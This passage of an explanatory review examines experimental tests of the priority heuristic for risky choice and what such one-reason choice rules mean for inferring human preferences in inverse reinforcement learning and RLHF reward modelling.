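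In the third study, 153 students chose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both gambles. As it rose from .01 to .10, .50, .90 and .99, the share choosing the $55 or $20 gamble fell from 83% to 71%, 49%, 22% and 17%. The priority heuristic predicts that choice every time, because the lowest prizes differ by $15, which exceeds the aspiration level of $10.

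A follow-up offered 231 students choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The rule predicts that people will choose $30 for sure over a .10, .50 or .90 chance of $100, but 91%, 41% and 11% took the $30, respectively. The rule matched the majority in 20 of the 48 choices. The follow-up also tested the rule's rounding to prominent numbers, which gives top prizes of $75, $100 and $140 the same aspiration level of $10. Under the rule, people should exchange these gambles for the same sure amount, but the amount rose with the prize when the chance of winning was .50 or .90.

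Many of these choices fall outside the range that Brandstätter and colleagues set for their rule, where one expected value is at most about twice the other. For example, a .99 chance of $100 is worth $99, and the other gamble is worth about $20. Such choices refute lexicographic semiorders as a general account of risky choice, but not a rule that people use only when expected values are close. The rule also fails in some choices within the range. In the second row of the table, the expected values are $55 and $50.50. The rule predicts that people will choose the safe gamble because its lowest prize is less likely, but 67% chose the risky one. In the third study, the ratio is also below two at every probability except .01.

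### Whether people choose in circles

To test transitivity, Birnbaum used the priority heuristic to find three gambles that should produce a cycle of preferences: ($100, .70), ($50, .78) and ($25, .85). The heuristic predicts that people will choose $100 over $50 and $50 over $25, because the probabilities in each pair differ by less than .10 and the larger prize decides. It also predicts that they will choose $25 over $100, because those probabilities differ by .15. Of 266 students, 84% preferred the $100 gamble to the $25 one. The students also saw a second, nearly identical set of three choices. The predicted cycle appeared 18 times in one set and nine times in the other, and no student showed it in both.

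This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because the choice that should complete the cycle is between options with expected values of $70 and $21.25. Brandstätter and colleagues would also expect people to prefer the option worth $70.

Tversky's original gambles are a better test because their expected values are close, between $1.46 and $1.83. Tversky had first selected people who leaned towards a cycle, but Birnbaum and Gutierrez repeated the experiment in 2007 without this step. Cycles were most common when pie charts replaced numerical probabilities. Even then, only 14 of 361 participants (3.9%) showed the predicted pattern twice, and an estimated 5.8% truly had such preferences.

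Birnbaum and LaCroix looked for a cycle of preferences among three gambles with even chances: $100 or $20, $60 or $27, and $45 or $34. They found it in one person in 260. They had predicted this cycle by assuming a fixed threshold of $10. Under the priority heuristic as published, the threshold between the last two gambles is $5 (a tenth of $60, rounded), and the predicted choices don't form a cycle. The result therefore counts more against a fixed-threshold semiorder than against the priority heuristic.

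Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments with a model in which people hold transitive rankings but may change them from one trial to the next. They found that this model could account for the vast majority of participants. A few people may have intransitive preferences, but the priority heuristic predicts that most people have them for Tversky's gambles.

### Tests inside the rule's limits

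Birnbaum published an experiment in 2008 that avoided the conditions the rule's creators had used to explain its earlier failures. In each pair, neither gamble dominated the other, and the ratio of expected values stayed below two. The 167 undergraduates who took part answered every question twice, and three of them played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Ten questions tested interactive independence. In five of them, one gamble paid $100 or $5 and the other paid $50 or $20, with the same chance of the better prize in both. The rule always picks the second gamble because its lower prize is $15 higher, which is more than the aspiration level of $10.

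| Chance of the better prize | Estimated share truly preferring $50 or $20 |
|---|---|
| .9 | 24% |
| .7 | 41% |
| .5 | 66% |
| .3 | 83% |
| .1 | 87% |

A probability that is the same in both gambles should have no effect on choice under any lexicographic semiorder. Expected utility, cumulative prospect theory and TAX all predict that it does, because a higher chance of the better prize gives more weight to the $50 difference between the gambles' better prizes.

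The main design also put cumulative prospect theory at risk. One of its four pairs of questions used these gambles:

- The first question offered S ($66 at .8, $8 at .1, $7 at .1) or R ($92 at .6, $90 at .1, $7 at .3).
- The second offered S′ ($66 at .7, $63 at .1, $7 at .2) or R′ ($92 at .7, $8 at .2, $7 at .1).

R′ is better than R, and S′ is worse than S. Under cumulative prospect theory, anyone who prefers R to S should therefore prefer R′ to S′, whatever the parameters. The priority heuristic predicts S and then R′, because each has the smaller chance of the $7 minimum. An estimated 90% of participants truly preferred R in the first question, but 66% preferred S′ in the second. Both theories exclude the combination of R and S′, yet 62% of participants truly preferred it in this pair of questions, and 36 to 44% did in the other three pairs.

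Across the eight questions, the rule matched the majority choice once, when the split was 52 to 48. TAX had predicted the combination of choices, because R splits its .7 chance of a top prize into $92 and $90, which gives that chance more weight, and S′ splits its top prize in the same way.

In *One-reason decision making in risky choice*, Benjamin Hilbig tested whether people decide on one reason. If they do, it shouldn't matter whether the other reasons agree with it. Hilbig generated pairs of gambles at random, kept those within the rule's limits, and sorted them by how many of three other considerations favoured the gamble that the rule picks: the rule's two remaining reasons and the expected value. For example, one gamble pays 4,000 with probability .40 and otherwise 1,200, and another pays 3,150 or 950 with even chances. The rule picks the second because its minimum is less likely,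 although both prizes and the expected value favour the first.

The 41 students chose the option the rule predicted in 63% of the 36 problems. Agreement was 19% when no other consideration favoured that option, 39% when one did, and 96% when two or three did. Hilbig then tested each student's choices against whichever of the six possible orders of reasons fitted them best. The original order fitted best for one student, and agreement still rose from 27% to 96% as more considerations favoured the predicted option. A high overall score can therefore come from problems in which the other considerations favour the same option as the decisive reason.

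In *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, Klaus Fiedler (2010) varied the rule's steps separately. Fifty participants imagined betting on horses, choosing between a safe and a risky option. When the minimum gains differed by a seventh of the top prize, the rule predicts the safe option regardless of the probabilities. Participants took the risky one in 61% of these choices when its worst outcome was 5 percentage points less likely than the safe option's, and in 88% when it was 40 points less likely. Overall, their choices matched the rule 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some problems had expected values that were far apart, but agreement was only 52.9% even when the ratio between them was at most 1.2. Participants largely agreed with one another, so their answers weren't random.

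In a 2008 study that Birnbaum summarises, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch chose problems for which the rule and cumulative prospect theory predict different choices, while controlling for expected value. Cumulative prospect theory correctly predicted the choices that the rule systematically got wrong.

### The adaptive toolbox

Brandstätter and colleagues believe that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each for a limited range of problems. In their account, people first look for a solution without conflict, where only one gamble has a clear advantage, and turn to the priority heuristic only if they find none. Rubinstein's similarity model describes this first step. Brandstätter and colleagues consider it a mistake to fault one heuristic for failing on problems that belong to another.

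This defense of the rule doesn't apply to the 2008 experiment. S has the better chance of its top prize, R has the larger top prize, and both differences exceed the aspiration levels, so the search for a solution without conflict fails and the priority heuristic should determine the choice. The same is true of the choice between a gamble paying $100 or $5 and one paying $50 or $20.

Birnbaum's wider objection is that nobody can refute the toolbox approach even in principle. Its proponents had listed triggering conditions but had not specified how people select a heuristic. Brandstätter and colleagues accept that specifying the triggers is "the task ahead", but they argue that opponents whose theories have adjustable parameters should also specify in advance which values apply in which situation.

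In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested the toolbox that Brandstätter and colleagues had assembled, which was testable because its contents were stated. It contained expected value, adding up the amounts, cancelling outcomes that both gambles share, the similarity heuristic and finally the priority heuristic. In one question, the 102 students chose between a gamble with equal chances of $2, $5 or $95 and one with equal chances of $2, $35 or $40. In another, $98 replaced the $2 in both gambles.

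With the shared $2, the priority heuristic predicts a choice of the gamble with the $95 prize, since the minimum gains and their probabilities are equal. With the shared $98, it predicts a choice of the other gamble, whose minimum is $35 instead of $5. The students did the reverse, with the median student taking the riskier gamble 15% of the time with the shared $2 and 89% with the shared $98. The other heuristics in the toolbox imply that the shared amount should make no difference, so no combination of these heuristics explains the reversal. Over the whole experiment, the priority heuristic matched 16 of 51 majority choices, and 90 of the 102 students reversed their preferences more often in the direction opposite to its prediction. Adding another heuristic to the toolbox would create a new theory that needs its own test.

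### How long people take

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig present the rule as a description of the steps people go through, so a choice that the minimum gains settle should take less time than one that requires all three comparisons. In their 2006 paper they timed 121 students and found that, for gambles with two outcomes, the median was 9.3 seconds for the first kind of choice and 10.1 seconds for the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is less than a second, and other theories can also explain it if the slower problems were harder.

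Hilbig's experiment distinguishes between these explanations, because each group of problems contained equal numbers of problems decided at the first, second and third steps of the rule. Students following the rule should therefore have taken equally long on each group. Instead, they averaged 7.7 seconds when all considerations favoured the same gamble and 9.9 seconds when two favoured each gamble. They evidently noticed conflicts among features that someone following the rule would ignore.

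### Where people look

The computer program Mouselab hides each amount and probability behind a box on the screen and records which boxes a person opens. Someone who multiplies amounts by probabilities should often move between an amount and its probability, while someone who compares the gambles one feature at a time should move from one gamble to the other.

In their comment *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) found that the rule explains some of the variation in attention to outcomes, but not the frequent moves between outcomes and their probabilities. Of their 28 statistical tests, 11 favored the rule, three went against it and 14 were not significant.

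Johnson's team had divided the number of moves between an amount and its probability by the number of moves between gambles on the same feature, and had taken a ratio above 1 as evidence against the rule. Brandstätter and colleagues objected that 1 is the wrong dividing line. For two-outcome gambles, weighing and adding predicts four moves of the first kind for each one of the second, a ratio of 4, while comparing features predicts two for every four, a ratio of 0.5. If half the participants weighed and added and half compared features, the average ratio would be 2.25.

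Their own table of predictions complicates this argument. If people read through both gambles before applying the priority heuristic, the expected ratio is between 1.25 and 2, depending on how many reasons they need. The expected ratio for weighing and adding is still 4.

*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) directly compared the two kinds of model. Thorsten Pachur wrote it with the three researchers who proposed the rule. Forty students in Berlin made 24 choices between gambles with similar expected values. The "expectation model" in the table stands for any theory in which people weigh each amount by its probability and add the results.

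| Move between boxes | Priority heuristic | Expectation model | Random opening | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amount and its probability | 42–50% | 57% | 14% | 35–38% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 29% | 17–19% |
| Same feature, other gamble | 25–33% | 14% | 14% | 23–26% |

The observed figures are closer to the rule in every row, with a ratio of about 1.5. But random opening would produce a ratio of 1, so careless clicking also moves the figures away from the expectation model and towards the rule. The predictions depend on the assumption that people read one whole gamble before the other.

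The number of times students opened the boxes supported the rule less well. Under the rule, they should have opened boxes more often when a choice required more reasons, but the average fell slightly, from 13.2 openings for one-reason choices to 11.9 for three-reason choices. Of ten comparisons of how often people looked at particular features, three supported the rule, two supported the expectation model and five supported neither. These frequencies depended mainly on how similar the gambles were. A second experiment compared easy and difficult problems. Pachur and colleagues concluded that people relied more on the priority heuristic in difficult problems and made more trade-offs in easy ones, as the toolbox account proposes.

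How often people appear to compare options feature by feature also depends on the recording method. Russo and Dosher (1983) found such comparisons in about half of people's eye movements but in more than two thirds of their spoken accounts. According to Brandstätter and colleagues, Mouselab, in which people open boxes on a screen to see information, generally gives the least support for such comparisons. The results might differ because opening boxes changes how people search, or because people describe their decisions as simpler than they were.

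Eye-tracking records attention without hiding the information in boxes. Susann Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, analysed the eye movements of 21 people choosing between gambles, many with nearly equal expected values, and another 36 choosing between randomly generated ones. Participants moved their eyes mostly within a gamble, and this did not change as the decision went on. They looked more at an amount when it was larger or more likely. After about two thirds of the decision, their attention shifted towards the gamble they went on to choose.

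The priority heuristic implies that people compare gambles with each other, and it doesn't predict that they will look longer at more likely amounts. But these results don't mean that people calculate expected utilities step by step. An earlier eye-tracking study by Glöckner and Herbold found mainly short fixations, which suggest quick, automatic processing rather than deliberate multiplication. Another, by Su and colleagues, found that people choosing freely searched very differently from people who were weighting amounts by their probabilities and adding them up.

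Fiedler and Glöckner favour models in which people combine the information automatically. In decision field theory, for example, a person imagines possible outcomes one at a time, likely ones more often, and the reactions build up until they favour one gamble strongly enough for the person to choose it. None of the models Fiedler and Glöckner considered accounts for all their results.

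## What such a rule means for inferring preferences from choices

Inferring what people value from what they choose requires an assumption about how values lead to choices, usually that people mostly pick the option they value more. Someone who follows the priority heuristic doesn't fit this assumption, because the rule never gives a gamble an overall value. Experiments suggest that few people follow the exact rule, but any rule that compares options one feature at a time can cause the same difficulty.

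### The noisily rational model

The noisily rational model allows for mistakes. If U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the utilities are equal and rises towards 100% as A's advantage grows, so people err most often when the options are nearly equally good. The number β sets how reliable the person is, from choosing at random at β = 0 to almost never erring at very high values.

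AI researchers use this model to learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the person wants it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to their choices and train the language model to score well on it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the model as the standard one for such comparisons, where it is called the Bradley–Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it is also the binary logit model of choice, and that pooling many people's choices gives a single score that depends partly on how the comparisons were sampled.

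The model allows for mistakes, but as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, a person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action to make mistakes in exactly this way. The priority heuristic describes someone who never makes those estimates.

### Fitting the model to two choices

The two problems behind the certainty effect show what happens when the model meets a person who follows the rule. This person takes 3,000 for sure over 4,000 with probability .80, and then takes 4,000 with probability .20 over 3,000 with probability .25. Set u(0) = 0. Under expected utility theory, the choices require that

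- u(3,000) > .80u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) is above .80
- .20u(4,000) > .25u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) is below .80.

No utility function meets both conditions, so the noisily rational model has to treat at least one choice as a mistake. To find the best fit, let d stand for β[u(3,000) − .80u(4,000)], the advantage of the sure amount in the first problem. The advantage of the 4,000 gamble in the second problem is β[.20u(4,000) − .25u(3,000)], which equals −d/4. The probabilities of the two observed choices are therefore

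P₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) and P₂ = 1/(1 + e^(d/4))

The best fit is the d that makes P₁ × P₂ as large as possible. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of this product to zero gives

1/(1 + e^d) = 1/[4(1 + e^(−d/4))]

The solution is d ≈ 1.72, so P₁ is about 85% and P₂ about 39%. The fit favours the first choice because its utility difference is four times as large, and the model predicts more mistakes when differences are small.

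More data of the same kind would not help, because the best fit would still be 85% and 39% even if the person made each choice a hundred times without deviating. An assistant that relied on the fitted utilities would pick 3,000 at .25 for this person, who turns that option down every time.

The model also cannot explain the results for groups. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the shares of participants who made these two choices (80% and 65%) add up to 145%. For a noisily rational person, P₁ and P₂ add up to at most about 127%, whatever the value of d. The same limit holds for the average of any group of such people, even if their utilities and error rates differ.

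Probability weighting solves this problem. The first choice then requires u(3,000)/u(4,000) to be above π(.80), and the second requires it to be below π(.20)/π(.25). With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for cumulative prospect theory, π(.80) is .61, u(3,000)/u(4,000) is .78 and π(.20)/π(.25) is .90, so both conditions hold.

Weighting cannot account for an intransitive cycle, because it still gives each gamble a single value. Suppose someone applies the priority heuristic to all ten pairs of Tversky's five gambles. Gamble a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d and e, d beats e and a, and e beats a and b. Every gamble wins twice and loses twice, so the best-fitting noisily rational model gives all five the same value and every choice a probability of 50%. The model therefore treats the choices as random, although a fixed rule determines all ten.

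This second failure matters less in practice because very few people show such cycles reliably. The certainty effect is common, but a model with probability weighting can account for it without assuming that anyone uses the priority heuristic.

### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

Behaviour alone cannot settle both a person's decision rule and their preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy π that specifies what the person does in every situation. Even an observer who knows all of π cannot tell from it which p and R produced it, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function.

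Such a planner looks contrived, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three unhelpful explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly to do whatever they do, and succeeds perfectly.
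- The person wants to avoid doing whatever they do, and fails perfectly.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. Someone who wants more money and follows the priority heuristic makes the same choices between gambles as someone who wants less money and follows the heuristic backwards, so no further choices of this kind could tell them apart.

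Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation would be longer than these three. They support this by pointing out how much detail an account of human biases must contain, and how often people disagree about what counts as a bias. One of their examples is Allais's pair of problems. Paul Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

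To infer preferences from choices, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. For the priority heuristic, it is easy to accept that people want more money, but harder to say whether a person who follows the rule is making a mistake. A helpful assistant should sometimes overrule the person's choice if the rule is a shortcut towards high expected utility, but should respect it if avoiding a bad minimum is part of what the person wants.

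### Modelling and learning biases

Early attempts to go beyond noisy rationality assumed that people had particular biases. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people overvalue immediate rewards. They also showed that a person who repeats the same mistake can mislead a model that assumes noisy rationality, because the repetition looks like a preference.

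Assuming the wrong bias can also lead to wrong inferences about preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

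Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the planner, using simulated people who moved around a small grid. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program is given the person's preferences for some of the tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain. They acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks because they use heuristics specific to each. If people choose from an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, as proponents of the priority heuristic believe, the assumption that they plan the same way across tasks holds only while they use the same heuristic.

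Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of a person's behaviour worsens inferences about their preferences. They simulated people with various biases, each adjustable in strength, and computed how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward function after watching them. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial beliefs. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

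A biased person could reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one if the observer knew the bias. In one example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side. In the first set of simulations, every bias except one based on prospect theory was more informative than rationality at some strength.

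This finding does not carry over to the priority heuristic in its original form. The rule's order and aspiration levels are fixed, so anyone who knows that a person follows it can predict each choice from the stated amounts and probabilities. Observing the choice then adds no information about how much more the person values 4,000 than 3,000. If thresholds differ between people, as they can in the related rules that Drechsler and colleagues derived, choices can reveal a person's thresholds. But a threshold only shows which differences the person treats as too small to matter, which is much less information than a utility function provides.

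### Attention, cycles and lexicographic choosers

Recent work on human feedback has reached the problem of cycles from another direction. Xing supposes that people notice some differences between answers more easily than others. The log odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by that of choosing the other, are then

ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention this comparison receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the shorter answer. In the noisily rational model, β is the same for every comparison and η is zero. If β varies between comparisons, a 50–50 split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that people missed a large difference between them.

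Xing proved that one score per option can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If someone applies the priority heuristic to Tversky's gambles with a 5% error rate, each of the five choices in the cycle has log odds of about 2.9 in the same direction. These add up to 14.7, so one score per gamble can't reproduce them exactly.

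Even when the majorities don't form a cycle, uneven attention can distort the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, but with 100 voters in each comparison, B gets 128 votes in total and A gets 120, so the fitted scores rank B first. A more flexible model would not recover the true values from the same votes, because different combinations of value, attention and default produce the same probabilities.

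Xing applied the test to 15,001 real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds, against 2.5% expected by chance. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, and Xing notes that it could come from pooling different voters and questions. Either uneven attention or voters who compare answers on one feature at a time would explain it.

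Response times could help separate these explanations, as they helped researchers test the priority heuristic. In data from 25 people judging the angles of bars, Xing found that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried some. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead explores training people or changing the question so that their answers fit the model the algorithm assumes.

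*An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) is the work that comes closest to the priority heuristic. In it, Cao, Nock and Davis simulated people using five choice rules and tested how well four statistical models learned each one. One rule was a lexicographic semiorder. Unlike the priority heuristic, it ranked the features at random, used a fixed threshold of .2 on features that ran from 0 to 1, and chose at random if no difference passed the threshold.

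No model was best for all five rules. With 300 training choices and 2 to 15 features, a neural network that processes both options identically learned the semiorder best. With 10 to 100 training choices and four features, a generalised additive model, which adds up a flexible curve for each feature, did better. The standard logit model was best in neither case. Going from 2 to 15 features worsened all four models' scores on the semiorder by 49% to 92%.

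These results show how well the models predict choices, which is easier than recovering what a person wants. A neural network can learn that someone picks the option with the better first feature without showing whether that person cares about the other features. Cao and colleagues also tested the models on 822 people's choices between energy policies. The neural network again had the best score, but nobody knows which rules those people used.

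*A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) reports that researchers in some health care experiments deleted responses that looked lexicographic, because such responses don't fit models in which people trade one feature against another. The resulting estimates describe only people whose responses fit the model.

### Two accounts of bounded rationality

Whether to treat a heuristic as a mistake depends partly on why people use it. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer distinguish three meanings of bounded rationality. Many economists take it to mean finding the best choice given the time, effort and money needed to gather information and think, while Kahneman used it for a catalogue of systematic errors. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer place the priority heuristic in a third tradition, in which people use simple rules that suit their environment and don't try to optimise.

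Proponents of the priority heuristic give two reasons why ignoring information can be sensible. A rule with few adjustable parts is less likely to overfit, and a rule that relies on one feature loses little when that feature is much more informative than the rest. They also deny that cycles in people's choices prove irrationality. Human senses have thresholds too and occasionally produce intransitive judgments, which people don't take as evidence that the senses are defective. These arguments show that one-reason rules can work well in general, but not that the priority heuristic gets people more of what they want when they choose between gambles.

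Resource rationality belongs to the optimising tradition, but it optimises the decision strategy instead of the choice. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the resource-rationality of a strategy as its benefit in a given environment minus the cost of using it. The best strategy has the highest net value among those a person's brain can carry out. Researchers can therefore derive heuristics from assumptions about costs, without having to think of the heuristics first.

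Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, using a Mouselab task with six gambles and four possible outcomes. Participants could see the probabilities but usually had to pay a fee to reveal each payoff. The researchers modelled each choice as a series of decisions about whether to reveal another payoff or stop, and used reinforcement learning to find approximately the best policy. They tested 2,368 people across 50 conditions, which differed in the stakes, the fee and the spread of the probabilities.

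The derived policies fell into four groups. Two were already known: comparing all gambles on the most probable outcome, and weighing nearly everything. In one of the two new groups, a person looks at payoffs for the most probable outcome and stops at the first gamble that is good enough. In the other, the person also checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

People used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as the theory predicted, for example by relying more on the most frugal one when clicks cost more. But they earned only 57% as many points as the derived policies, and more than a third of the gap came from choosing at random when they should have looked at something. *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), the published version, likewise concludes that people generally use their limited resources well but don't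 fully exploit the structure of the environment.

The priority heuristic is not among the four strategies, and the task gives it little chance to appear. A person would have to reveal all four of a gamble's payoffs to be sure of its minimum gain, so the heuristic's first step would mean paying to open all 24 boxes. In the problems that Brandstätter and colleagues studied, people could already see every amount, and the effort lay in thinking about them. A fair test would need to estimate how much effort that thinking takes and then derive the best strategy for choosing between two fully described gambles.

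If such derivations succeeded, they could help infer people's preferences by showing which strategies a person with given values would probably use. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility but expect it to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object to explaining biases as the best strategies for the environment humans evolved in, because this assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.
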